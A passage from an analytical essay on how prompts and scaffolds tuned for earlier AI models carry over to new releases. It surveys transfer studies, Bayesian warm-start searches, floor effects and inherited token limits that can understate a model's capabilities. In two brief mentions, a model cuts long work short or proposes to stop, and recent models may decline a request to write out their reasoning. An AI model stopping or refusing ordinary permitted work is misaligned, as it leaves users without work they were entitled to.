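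By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained more from tuning than any other model, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% on average with its best optimizer, but the prompt selected for it hurt five of the seven others. The size of a prompt's gain on the model it was tuned for was therefore a poor guide to whether it would help other models.

The contents of the prompts may explain this. About 78% of the text in Flash Lite's best prompts was worked examples, whereas the optimizer that did best for Jev writes long instructions about how to look for a move. Jev also cannot make an illegal move or break the output format, so the only errors its optimizer could correct were bad moves. A prompt tuned this way is less likely to contain fixes for one model's formatting errors. However, Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation by swapping parts of the prompts, and one good prompt and one bad one are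 weak evidence.

For one model, the inherited prompt did better than the prompts optimized for it. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.5% of the puzzles with the original sentence, 16.3% on average with the best of the six optimizers, and 17.6% with Jev's prompt. The transfer gap therefore has the wrong sign, so the optimizers must have missed a better prompt. This is a good reason to test old winning prompts even when a full search is planned, since the search might not reach them.

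Several features of the study make prompts look more portable than they may be. For each source model, Lesort and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest score in a single run on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles, so a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles has an advantage with every model. They also compared the prompts with one bare sentence, which is easier to beat than the carefully written default prompt of an existing scaffold. Finally, no optimizer achieved a statistically significant gain for GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Muse Spark even on the source model itself, so there was little improvement to transfer from their prompts.

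### Scaffolds for repairing software

A scaffold can go wrong in more ways than a prompt, because it also controls which tools the model has, when it stops and what information it keeps. It isn't clear that these choices matter less for stronger models. In Starace's pre-registered comparison on GAIA, the gap between scaffolds did not generally shrink as models became more capable, although the difference in web tools makes this result harder to interpret.

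Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, automated the tuning of scaffolds for agents that repair security flaws. The starting point is a single agent with a command line. In each round:

1. The model attempts 24 training flaws, twice each, in the current scaffold.
2. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as the optimizer, reads the full record of every attempt and writes two alternative plans, each with up to six changes to the instructions, tools, memory or control code.
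3. The current scaffold and both revised ones run on a separate set of tasks, and the better revision replaces the current scaffold only if it passes a statistical test and then a second one on fresh runs.

In the builds for two of Google's Gemma 4 models, 17 of 22 rounds ended with no change. The accepted changes still raised the larger Gemma's score on SEC-bench, a test of 200 real flaws, from 45.5% to 77.7%, and the smaller one's from 4.8% to 40.8%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B rose from 59.5% to 91.8%.

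The records also show why a scaffold might fit only one model. The larger Gemma fell into a loop in 37% of its runs and repeated a command 23 times per run on average, so its scaffold interrupts it after three repetitions and lets it start over with a note to itself. The smaller Gemma gave up early, after a median of 16 steps, often without checking its patch, so its scaffold doesn't let it finish until a special tool has rebuilt the program and confirmed the repair. Removing the guard against loops from the smaller model's scaffold made no measurable difference. GPT-OSS-120B kept corrupting files with multi-line editing commands and mainly needed a better editing tool.

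Lbath and colleagues then took four of these pairs of models and gave one model in each pair the other's scaffold. The table shows the change from the starting scaffold, in percentage points.

| Scaffold tuned for | Change for that model | Model that inherited it | Change for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.0 | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |
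| Gemma-4-31B | +32.2 | Nemotron-3.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +36.1 | Nemotron-3.5 | 0.0 |

As with the chess prompts, how much a scaffold helped the model it was tuned for did not predict how much it would help another. The two scaffolds that helped their own models most did not help Nemotron. Muse-Glimmer's scaffold did not help Muse-Glimmer, which already solved 87.5% of the tasks with the starting scaffold, but it greatly improved Gemma-4-31B's performance. Lbath and colleagues suggest that this scaffold spells out general repair procedures that a strong model follows without being told, so only weaker models need the instructions.

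Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from its own scaffold and 24.5 points, about three-quarters as much, from the inherited one, a transfer gap of 7.7 points. But Claude Opus 5.5 was the optimizer that built Gemma's own scaffold, while Muse-Glimmer built the inherited one. When Muse-Glimmer built a scaffold for Gemma, the gain was 26.7 points, only 2.2 points (about four tasks) more than with the inherited scaffold. Most of the apparent gap may therefore reflect the stronger optimizer rather than a better fit to the model.

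The same correction leaves a real gap for GPT-OSS-120B. Muse-Glimmer added only 3.8 points when it tuned a scaffold for this model, while Opus 5.5 added 32.2. The transfer gap is therefore 16 points measured against Muse-Glimmer's scaffold and 44 measured against Opus 5.5's. Either way, the evaluator would have done better with the untuned starting scaffold than with the transferred one.

### Which parts of a scaffold carry over

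In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the parts of a scaffold that transfer to other models. They used several optimizers to tune ten scaffolds for one small proprietary model, then ran the scaffolds unchanged on two open-weight models. The results cover 108 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark in which an agent has to resolve real issues from software projects.

On average, the ten scaffolds barely helped the new models. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 28.1% of the tasks in the plain scaffold and an average of 26.5% in the inherited ones, eight of which lowered its score. Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 13.9% in the plain scaffold and about one point more on average in the inherited ones. These differences are within the noise. The scaffolds had mostly added only 1.5 to 4.3 points on the models they were tuned for, so there was also little benefit to carry over.

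One scaffold was an exception and raised Qwen's score by 7.1 points, to 21.0%. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared its records with those from the plain scaffold on all 108 tasks. In the plain scaffold, Qwen made every code change through the command line, where quotation marks and other special characters have to be handled exactly right. The inherited scaffold had an editing tool that bypasses the command line. With it, Qwen solved eight additional tasks. In all eight, the attempt with the plain scaffold had failed because faulty quoting kept the change from reaching the file.

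Another of the ten scaffolds came from an optimizer that also revised its own tools and notes. It had been one of the best on the small model it was tuned for, but it consisted largely of corrections to that model's behaviour, and Qwen scored slightly lower with it than with the plain scaffold. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that fixes for tool-use errors common to many models transfer to other models, while adjustments to one model's quirks do not.

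Results on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, support this. The agent there sends one command per turn and never passes code through the same kind of quoting, so the problem the editing tool fixes did not arise. No inherited scaffold produced a comparable jump, and seven of the ten made Qwen perform worse. A fix helps only where the fault it repairs occurs, which depends on both the model and the task environment.

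Changing the tasks hurt the performance of tuned scaffolds much less than changing the model did. In a separate set of experiments, Wang, Ge and colleagues tuned scaffolds on Python tasks and tested them with the same model on newer tasks, most of them in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. Scaffolds from the full VERSE method still scored 2.8 to 10.3 points above the plain scaffold. Reusing an old scaffold is therefore probably safer when an evaluator adds tasks for the same model than when they change the model and keep the tasks.

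A more favourable result comes from two models by the same developer. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6 on GAIA2, where an assistant handles requests on a simulated smartphone. The scaffold raised Opus's score from 53.0% to 62.0% on users whose data the optimizer had not used. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.6 points with the same scaffold.

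This is the clearest case in which a tuned scaffold kept most of its value. In the joint Gaussian process, a standardised score of y on the source model predicts a score of ρy on the target, so the fraction of a gain that carries over is a rough estimate of ρ, if scores vary equally widely on both models and the starting scaffold is about average. Here that fraction is 5.6/9.0, or 0.62. A correlation of 0.62 reduces the standard deviation of a prediction by only 22%, so even in this case a surrogate model's predictions of how other scaffolds would do on Haiku would be quite uncertain.

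The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a single scaffold. When Park and colleagues repeated the whole optimization for Opus, the new scaffold scored 58.6% on that model, a gain of 5.6 points. The loss from switching models was no larger than the difference between two scaffolds tuned for the same model.

Park and colleagues also sort changes to a scaffold into two kinds, which may help an evaluator decide what to keep. Capability patches change code, for example by adding or repairing a tool, while steering patches change only text, such as rules in the prompt or reminders before an action. On development tasks with Opus, the two kinds fixed failures about equally often, but capability patches broke fewer previously successful tasks (8%, against 17% for steering patches). The editing tool that helped Qwen would count as a capability patch, and much of what failed to transfer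 was steering. But nobody has yet moved the two kinds between models separately, and they depended on each other in the scaffold for the smaller Gemma, which had gained 36 points in total. Removing its three tools erased 30 of those points, and restoring the original instructions erased all 36.

### Adapting the old version

An evaluator can also start a further search from the inherited prompt or scaffold, which is warm-starting in its usual sense. The fair comparison is with both unchanged reuse and a new search from the default.

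PromptBridge adapts prompts by learning how good prompts for two models differ:

1. For each of 54 coding tasks, a search finds a good prompt for the source model and another for the target model.
2. GPT-5 reads the pairs and writes a summary of how prompts for the target differ from prompts for the source.
3. When a new task comes with a prompt for the source model only, GPT-5 rewrites it according to the summary.

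The idea depends on the differences being similar from task to task. To check this, Wang, Liu and colleagues turned prompts into numerical vectors and compared the direction of change from source to target on five benchmarks. The directions were positively related across tasks for both model pairs they examined. The scores are better evidence, because prompts with similar wording may not have similar effects. The table shows the average scores over the five benchmarks for PromptBridge and for simply asking GPT-5 to improve the prompt for the named model.

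| Target model | Unchanged prompt (%) | Rewritten on request (%) | Rewritten from the learned summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

With the learned summary, all three target models score about 5.5 points higher than with the unchanged prompt, and o3 comes within a point of the prompts tuned for it directly (69.8%). However, if the unchanged prompt was actually the default one, these are gains over an untuned prompt. That doubt doesn't apply to the agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which also consists of real software issues, Wang, Liu and colleagues first tuned a prompt for o4-mini and then adapted it. Adapting the prompt instead of reusing it unchanged raised the number of resolved issues by 27% for o3, 16% for Llama and 2.5% for GPT-4o.

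The results depend heavily on how the adapter receives the earlier prompts. Llama scored 69% on HumanEval with the unchanged prompt and 80% when GPT-5 adapted the prompt using the summary. When GPT-5 was given a single pair of prompts instead of the summary, Llama scored only 41%. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the adapter copies details specific to the example's task. An evaluator who asks a language model to "update" an old prompt from one example could run into the same problem.

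Adapting prompts also helped less inside a scaffold. In MapCoder, which divides a programming problem among four agents, Llama solved 87.6% of HumanEval with unchanged prompts and 87.8% with adapted ones. When only the planning agent switched to Llama, adaptation lowered the score from 92.1% to 87.2%. MapCoder tests its code on sample inputs and repairs it, which may correct many of the errors that a poorly matched prompt causes.

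PromptBridge doesn't train model weights, but its search can require many runs of the target model. It uses 20 questions per task, up to 20 passes through them, and up to ten revisions whenever an answer is wrong. These limits allow about 4,400 runs for each task and nearly 240,000 for all 54. Actual use is lower because the search skips questions once the model has solved them. This much computation makes sense for a company that has hundreds of prompts to move and can test them with short answers. An evaluator with one scaffold and tasks that run for hours would do better to put the same effort into tuning that scaffold directly.

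Wang, Ge and colleagues did roughly this with the ten inherited scaffolds, giving each one two more rounds of tuning with the new model. In their main experiments, a round took roughly 200 agent runs. After two rounds, the average score on Qwen was two to three points higher than when reusing the scaffolds unchanged, but on DeepSeek it was only 0.1 points higher.

They also tried two cold starts per model, tuning from the plain scaffold. The best warm start finished ahead of the best cold start (22.8% against 17.9% on Qwen, and 33.0% against 24.4% on DeepSeek), and they conclude that tuning once and then adapting can be practical. But there were ten warm starts and only two cold ones, and the best of ten noisy results tends to beat the best of two. If all the runs had been equally good on average and varied as much as the ten warm starts did, the best of ten would still be expected to win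 by about four points on Qwen and three on DeepSeek. That accounts for most of the difference on Qwen and about a third on DeepSeek.

A stricter comparison uses only the two optimizers that ran both ways.

| New model | Optimizer | Inherited scaffold, unchanged (%) | Inherited scaffold after two rounds (%) | Plain scaffold after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Self-revising optimizer | 13.0 | 15.4 | 17.9 |
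| Qwen3-Coder-480B | VERSE | 12.7 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Self-revising optimizer | 26.6 | 26.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | VERSE | 28.7 | 27.2 | 23.2 |

The warm start ended ahead in three of the four cases, by 2.4 points on average over all four. This supports warm-starting, but each result comes from a single tuning run, and repeated runs of one method can differ by several points. The cold starts were also not completely cold, because both optimizers kept the tools and notes they had written for themselves while working on the small model. DeepSeek's scores after two rounds were all below the 28.1% it scored in the plain scaffold with no tuning, so the warm start was better than the cold start on that model mainly because it lowered the score less.

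Whether adaptation is worth the effort also depends on how much work it takes to start again. Lbath and colleagues built the scaffold for Gemma-4-31B from scratch with 190 training runs, 85 minutes of optimizer time and about $22 in optimizer fees. The 190 runs exclude the tests used to decide whether to accept a change, which add at least 120 runs per round if each of the 40 test tasks is run once per scaffold. Even so, a fresh build of four rounds could take fewer runs than the roughly 1,000 that METR makes in the evaluation itself. Each run would cost much more for a frontier model, but the proportions might be similar. If they are, inheriting a scaffold brings only a modest saving, and an evaluator has the budget to tune from the default as well.

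### From other models to the next release

None of these studies tunes a configuration for one release, runs it on the next release of the same model line, and compares the result with both the default and a configuration tuned for the newer release. Applying their results to this case requires at least two adjustments, which work in opposite directions.

Successive releases usually have more in common than models from different developers. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the transfer gap to differences in training data, human feedback and message formats. Llama 3, for example, has a special role for tool calls that OpenAI's models lack. A developer often keeps such conventions from one release to the next, so results across developers probably exaggerate this part of the gap. (Exceptions occur, as Anthropic's advice to review old prompts for Claude Fable 5.2 shows.)

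However, prompts don't always transfer well even between models in the same family. Wang, Liu and colleagues also moved prompts between different sizes of the same model, such as from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion-parameter one. The target model nearly always did best with its own prompt, and on one hard coding benchmark the inherited prompt lowered the score by as much as 50–70%. That loss is smaller than it sounds, because the benchmark has 106 problems and even the large Llama solved only about a quarter of them. For a model that solves ten, losing half the score means losing five problems. The two Gemma models are clearer evidence that prompts may not transfer within a family, because they failed in almost opposite ways.

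The other adjustment is for the direction of transfer. A new release is normally stronger than the model before it, but Haiku, Gemma-4-31B and the small Llama all inherited scaffolds from stronger models. A weak model can gain from procedures that a strong model's scaffold spells out, while a stronger new model may no longer need the help it inherits. That help can still be harmless. In the chess results, Jev's prompt helped several much stronger models, and Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts moved well from small models to larger ones and badly in reverse. But a scaffold can hold a strong model back more than a prompt can, because it can cut off a long run, interrupt a repeated command that had a purpose, or require a check that the model no longer needs.

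The tested transfer most like a real model upgrade is from GPT-4o to o3 on Terminal-Bench, where the prompt tuned for GPT-4o did no better than the default. Both models come from OpenAI and o3 is stronger, but o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, so this was a larger change than most releases bring. METR also needed a different scaffold when reasoning models arrived, because o1-preview and o1 did poorly in the one that suited their predecessors. Old configurations may work better between releases that are trained in similar ways, as METR's mostly trouble-free reuse of its general scaffolds suggests. However, those scaffolds were never tuned closely to a single model, and the transfer studies suggest that such scaffolds are more likely to keep working on new models.

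The transfer gap will also be hard to measure for the most capable new models. The large gains in the repair study came from an optimizer stronger than the model being tuned. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points when Opus 5.5 tuned its scaffold, but 6.5 when it tuned its own. Evaluators of a new frontier model have no stronger model to use as the optimizer, only its predecessor, the new model itself, other developers' models and human engineers. The configuration they find may fall well short of the new model's best, which would make the inherited configuration look closer to optimal than it is.

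## How inherited choices hide what is new in a release

An inherited configuration can do well on a new model while a much better one goes untested. In a formal search, the old model's failures may skew the surrogate model's predictions for the new one, or the prior may rule out the best configuration. The same thing happens without a formal search when a prompt restricts the new model to behavior that suited the old one, or when the scaffold keeps an old token limit or lacks a tool the new model could use.

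### Old failures as evidence

Take two configurations, B and C, whose scores reveal nothing about each other. On the standard scale, B scored +1 on the old model and C scored −1.5. On the new model B still scores +1, but C would score +2, because this is the first version able to use it. The evaluator doesn't know that yet. The joint Gaussian process predicts ρy for each configuration with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so with ρ = 0.9 and κ = 2 the upper confidence bounds are

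B: 0.9 × 1 + 2 × 0.436 = 1.77

C: 0.9 × (−1.5) + 2 × 0.436 = −0.48

The search tests B first, and B scores 1. If there is no noise, this test gives B's exact score, so B's bound falls to 1, which is still far above C's. The search will therefore never test C, however large the budget. If a standard deviation is 15 points, the evaluator reports a maximum that is 15 points too low.

C gets a test only if its bound exceeds B's score:

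−1.5ρ + 2√(1 − ρ²) > 1

This holds only when ρ is below about 0.49.

| Assumed correlation ρ | B's bound before any test | C's bound | Does C get a test after B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.21 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.98 | No |
| 0.7 | 2.13 | 0.38 | No |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | −0.48 | No |

Even old results that only weakly predict the new model's, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, are enough to exclude C. Giving more weight to uncertainty isn't a practical remedy at high correlations, because at ρ = 0.9 the weight κ would have to be above 5.4.

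The evaluator also gets no warning. The surrogate model predicted 0.9 for B and the test returned 1.0, which looks like good evidence that old results carry over.

A better estimate of the correlation would not necessarily help. Suppose 49 of 50 configurations keep their old scores and C's score rises by 3.5 standard deviations. The true correlation across all 50 is then 0.88. An evaluator who knew this figure exactly would give C a bound of −0.37 and still never test it. The correlation summarises how configurations behave on the whole, but a new capability may show up in only one or two of them. C's real score is about seven standard deviations above its prediction, which is practically impossible under a Gaussian process.

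A configuration with no record has a bound of 2, so the search tests it even before B. The search therefore tests a scaffold that engineers wrote last week but not C, because someone tested C one version too early.

### Scores at the floor

C's old score may have accurately measured a bad match between the configuration and the old model. But often the old model was too weak for the test to show anything, because scores were so close to zero that they couldn't distinguish a useless configuration from one the model was too weak to use. This is called a floor effect.

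This happens easily with long tasks. In an invented example, a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A new tool makes each step somewhat more reliable.

| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, success per step | 70% | 80% |
| Old model, success on the whole task | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| New model, success per step | 95% | 98% |
| New model, success on the whole task | 36% | 67% |

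If an evaluator ran the old model once on each of 50 such tasks in both scaffolds, there would be a 54% chance that both would score zero. The scaffolds would then look equally useless in the record, even though their scores on the new model are 31 points apart.

Standardising the scores can make this worse. Suppose 40 configurations solved none of the 50 tasks and another ten solved two each. The average score is 0.8% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so the surrogate model is given +2 for each of the ten and −0.5 for each of the other 40. A difference of two solved tasks, which may have been luck, has become a difference of 2.5 standard deviations. If every configuration scored zero, the score function is flat, which is the pattern that may have misled HyperBO's learned prior.

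According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even in scaffolds that gave them extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it in a minimal scaffold that supplied only screenshots. An evaluator guided by the earlier results would have kept the extra tools. Fable 5 would probably have finished the game with them too, but the evaluator would not have learned that the model could play from screenshots alone.

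The scaffold can also keep scores at the floor. OpenAI reports that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game with the official scaffold, but that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the scaffold retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. Anyone comparing prompts on that game with the official scaffold would probably have concluded that prompts made no difference.

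A correlation between the two versions' scores, estimated from tasks that both can partly do, is a poor guide to tasks that only the new version can do. The old version's scores barely vary on those tasks, so they are almost no help in predicting the new version's scores.

### Priors that exclude the truth

In the example of B and C, a large enough κ would have got C tested. But no value of κ can help if the evaluator has given C a probability of zero by removing it from the list, freezing the setting that distinguishes it, or narrowing a range so that C falls outside it.

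Wu, Manton and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning*, worked out how much such a mistake worsens predictions in a simpler problem, where a program predicts a series of results one at a time. The loss for each result is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave it. The regret is the program's total loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

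In their example, each result is either 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.8 in the source data and 0.6 in the target data. The prior wrongly limits the difference between the two probabilities to at most 0.1. With plenty of source data, the program's estimate of the first probability is 0.8, so the prior restricts its estimate of the second to between 0.7 and 0.9. As target results arrive, that second estimate falls to 0.7 and stays there, even after infinitely many results.

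From then on, each result costs on average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the nearest value that the prior allows:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Wu and colleagues prove that, once there are enough data, the regret after n results is at least n times this amount. A program that ignores the source data and considers every probability possible makes smaller and smaller errors, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of n. Their formulas give approximately the following values, if that program starts from a uniform prior:

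| Target results | Regret without source data | Regret with the wrong prior (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 226 |

In the long run, a prior that excludes the true value does much more harm than one that gives it a low probability. If the prior density at the true value is ω, and ω is above zero, the long-run penalty relative to the uniform prior is fixed at ln(1/ω). Suppose the program puts 99% of its prior probability on the range from 0.7 to 0.9 and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all other values. The density at 0.6 is then 0.0125, and the penalty is about 4.4. After about 300 results, this program is better off than one with the strict prior, and its advantage keeps growing.

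A prior that gives the target's true parameters a very small density, rather than none, can still do a lot of harm in a short search. Wu and colleagues simulated a two-parameter problem with a normal prior, which gives every parameter value some density. They centred the prior on the source's parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, and put the target's true parameters 0.5 away in one direction and 0.35 in the other. The same formula gives a fixed cost of about 16. Simulated regret was much higher with the source data than without them.

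An evaluator's equivalent of the strict prior would be to assume that a release never changes a configuration's success rate by more than 10 points. OpenAI's best score with ARC Prize's Standard scaffold rose by 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The theorem concerns prediction, but an error in the prior is harder to notice when searching for the best configuration. The program in the example sees every target result, so anyone who compared its estimate of 70% with the observed 60% would notice the mistake. A search produces results only for the configurations it tests, so the evaluator never sees the score that would expose a mistaken exclusion. If the excluded configuration C is one standard deviation better than anything still on the list, every test adds at least one standard deviation to the total shortfall. A cold start that keeps C on the list can bring its average shortfall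 per test towards zero.

### Instructions written for weaker models

A prompt can also restrict the new model's behaviour within each run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the same detail can "narrow the model's search space" or make its answers mechanical. This refers to the model's search for a way to do the task, but narrowing it also limits the evaluator's search for capabilities, because ten variants of a prompt that all prescribe the same steps will mostly lead to the same approach.

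OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells customers to treat the model as a new family and to start from the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements, which amounts to a cold start for the prompt.

Anthropic did much the same with Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model not to write planning or analysis documents unless asked, and to "work from conversation context, not intermediate files". But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 does particularly well when it can write down lessons from earlier runs and consult them later. An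 evaluator who had copied the old rule into a scaffold might have stopped Fable 5 from keeping such notes.

The removal is weaker evidence of hidden capability than it may seem. If the long prompt had been holding the models back on those evaluations, removing it should have raised their scores, but Anthropic reports no gain. The result shows that these models didn't need the deleted text for those tasks, and that the text didn't measurably hurt their performance either. Anthropic gives no scores or numbers of tasks, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect had to be for the evaluations to detect it.

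Anthropic makes a stronger claim about skills, which are reusable files of instructions for particular kinds of work. It says skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse, but it again gives no figures. Developers see far more of their models' behaviour than outside evaluators do, so their advice deserves some weight. But they wrote it for people building products, who also care about cost, speed and tone.

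Deleting every old instruction would be a mistake too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends telling a model to check its answer before it finishes, because this reliably catches errors. Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it already checks its own work, and an inherited instruction to do so can make it check too much and use up tokens. Anthropic recommends explicit checks for long runs of Fable 5. The guide tells readers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model and to retest it before using it on another. It also lists prompts and scaffolds designed for earlier models among the things that need attention on Fable 5.2. OpenAI's advice, likewise, is about GPT-5.5 and may not hold for GPT-6.

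Some old instructions can change which model answers. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before the answer used to be a standard way to raise scores. Anthropic now warns that Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models might decline such a request. Customers can choose to have requests that Fable 5 declines rerouted automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who used the old prompt with rerouting turned on would record some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

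In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally proposes to stop or cuts its work short, most often when the scaffold displays a countdown of the remaining tokens. METR's researcher had added messages about remaining tokens to Claude Code and Codex when testing Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That was reasonable for those models, but reusing the adapted scaffolds could lower Fable 5's score.

### Token limits from earlier tests

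Until recently, evaluators had good reason not to raise the token limit. Many older models lost track of their progress and couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added expense, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. When AISI and the AI security company Irregular gave several models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per task, they found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluations typically allow.

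This is close to a real case of B and C, where B is a short budget and C is a very long one. The records of older models correctly show that long budgets helped little, so a warm start based on those records would keep testing with short budgets.

AISI measured its trend in cyber capabilities with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The limit was meant to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate time horizons.

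The choice of limit affected the trend itself. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. For the most capable models, the higher limit raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours.

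Testing every version in the same way leaves the trend intact if the loss from poor elicitation is constant, but here it was not. Going from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, and older models gained less from the larger budget. The fixed limit therefore understated both how capable the newest models were and how fast capabilities were growing.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the number of tokens agents needed with the time a skilled person would take, and found that token use grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the number of tokens needed to measure it grows roughly 3.5 to 6 times a year. Growth may be slower because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. AISI has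 also tested the relationship only on cyber and software tasks, with a lot of variation between them.

Single runs with longer budgets are affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times and from diminishing returns, since each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so going from 25% to 30% would take about as many tokens as reaching 25%.

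Evaluators can just as easily inherit a limit on attempts without noticing. A scaffold may end the run at the model's first answer, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that letting models submit repeatedly improved performance across most benchmarks. In some runs, the models were also told whether an answer was correct. That feedback may not be available in real use, so providing it can change what the evaluation measures.

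A token limit that is too low can also mislead the search on later releases. Suppose an evaluator tries scaffold C on a new model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but C needs 20 million. The evaluator records the low score as a result for C, so the search on the next version starts with evidence against C, even if the evaluator has since raised the limit.

### Missing tools and discarded reasoning

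Most lists of things to vary include prompts and budgets, but not tools that the scaffold has never had. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to use the command line and a cropping tool on images that are blurry, noisy or upside down, so a scaffold without these tools lacks something the model learned to rely on. Fable 5 is also much more dependable than Opus 4.8 at directing several subagents at once, but this improvement can't appear in a scaffold that runs a single loop.

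A setting can also keep its name but no longer mean the same thing. By default, GPT-5.5 receives images of up to about 10 million pixels without shrinking them, a change OpenAI made partly to improve the model's use of computers. The "high" setting allows only 2.5 million pixels. An evaluator who chose "high" for an earlier model and kept it would limit GPT-5.5 to a quarter of the pixels it can receive by default.

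ARC-AGI-3 provides the largest measured effect. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups. The model scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models that retains the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. It scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold, which does neither. In November, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard scaffold.

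Someone who used only the standard scaffold would have seen the best score rise by 7.6 points between the two releases and thought the newer model was still 30 points short of the maximum. With the adapted scaffold, both models are at the ceiling, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress between them.

The adapted scaffold alone can't explain a score near 100%, although a headline in The Next Web said *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The scaffold doesn't supply any solutions. It returns the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it the same two features. Still, the standard figure is better for ranking models, because ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every model the same interface, and a score from a set-up built for one company's models isn't comparable with other companies' standard scores. The adapted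 figure is much closer to the most that Astra can do.

OpenAI found the problem because the low scores conflicted with other evidence about the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed, so its failure at simple puzzle games was surprising. Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability may have no such evidence, and they may expect a low score on a difficult task.

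The same fault could easily return in other scaffolds. On Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models, rewriting earlier messages or summarising old turns in place invalidates all the later reasoning already in the history. Scaffolds for long tasks often shorten the history in ways like these, so one that worked well with older models could make Fable 5.2 lose much of its earlier thinking.

### When a general scaffold loses nothing

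There is also good evidence that old scaffolds often do no harm. METR found no significant difference between its general scaffolds and the developers' own coding agents, and quadrupling the token limit barely changed its result for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI cites METR's findings as a reason to doubt that larger budgets help on all software tasks. Fable 5's success at Pokémon suggests that stronger models need less from a scaffold, although Starace's comparison on GAIA did not support this. Anthropic's models did no measurably worse with the full old system prompt than with most of it removed. A simple loop that passes on commands and their output contains few instructions that could go out of date.

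These findings are compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 result because the scaffolds differed in other ways. METR compared scaffolds with different instructions, planning steps and editing tools. A capable model can often work around a clumsy instruction or an awkward editor, but not a scaffold that deletes its reasoning or ends the run while the model is still making progress.

The case for keeping a general scaffold is strong when most runs end because the model has submitted an answer, when the scaffold passes back everything the developer's interface returns, and when the previous version already solved a fair share of the tasks. It is weak when many runs hit the token limit, when the previous version scored near zero, or when the release brought tools or forms of memory that the scaffold doesn't support.

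METR's null result is also a finding about earlier versions, and evaluators can rely on it for too long. Public models can now do tasks of up to about 27 hours. If an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task, AISI's relationship implies that it would use 10 to 27 times as many on a 27-hour task, well beyond the 8 million per run that were enough for Opus 4.5.

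## Ways to keep the savings and still test for new capabilities

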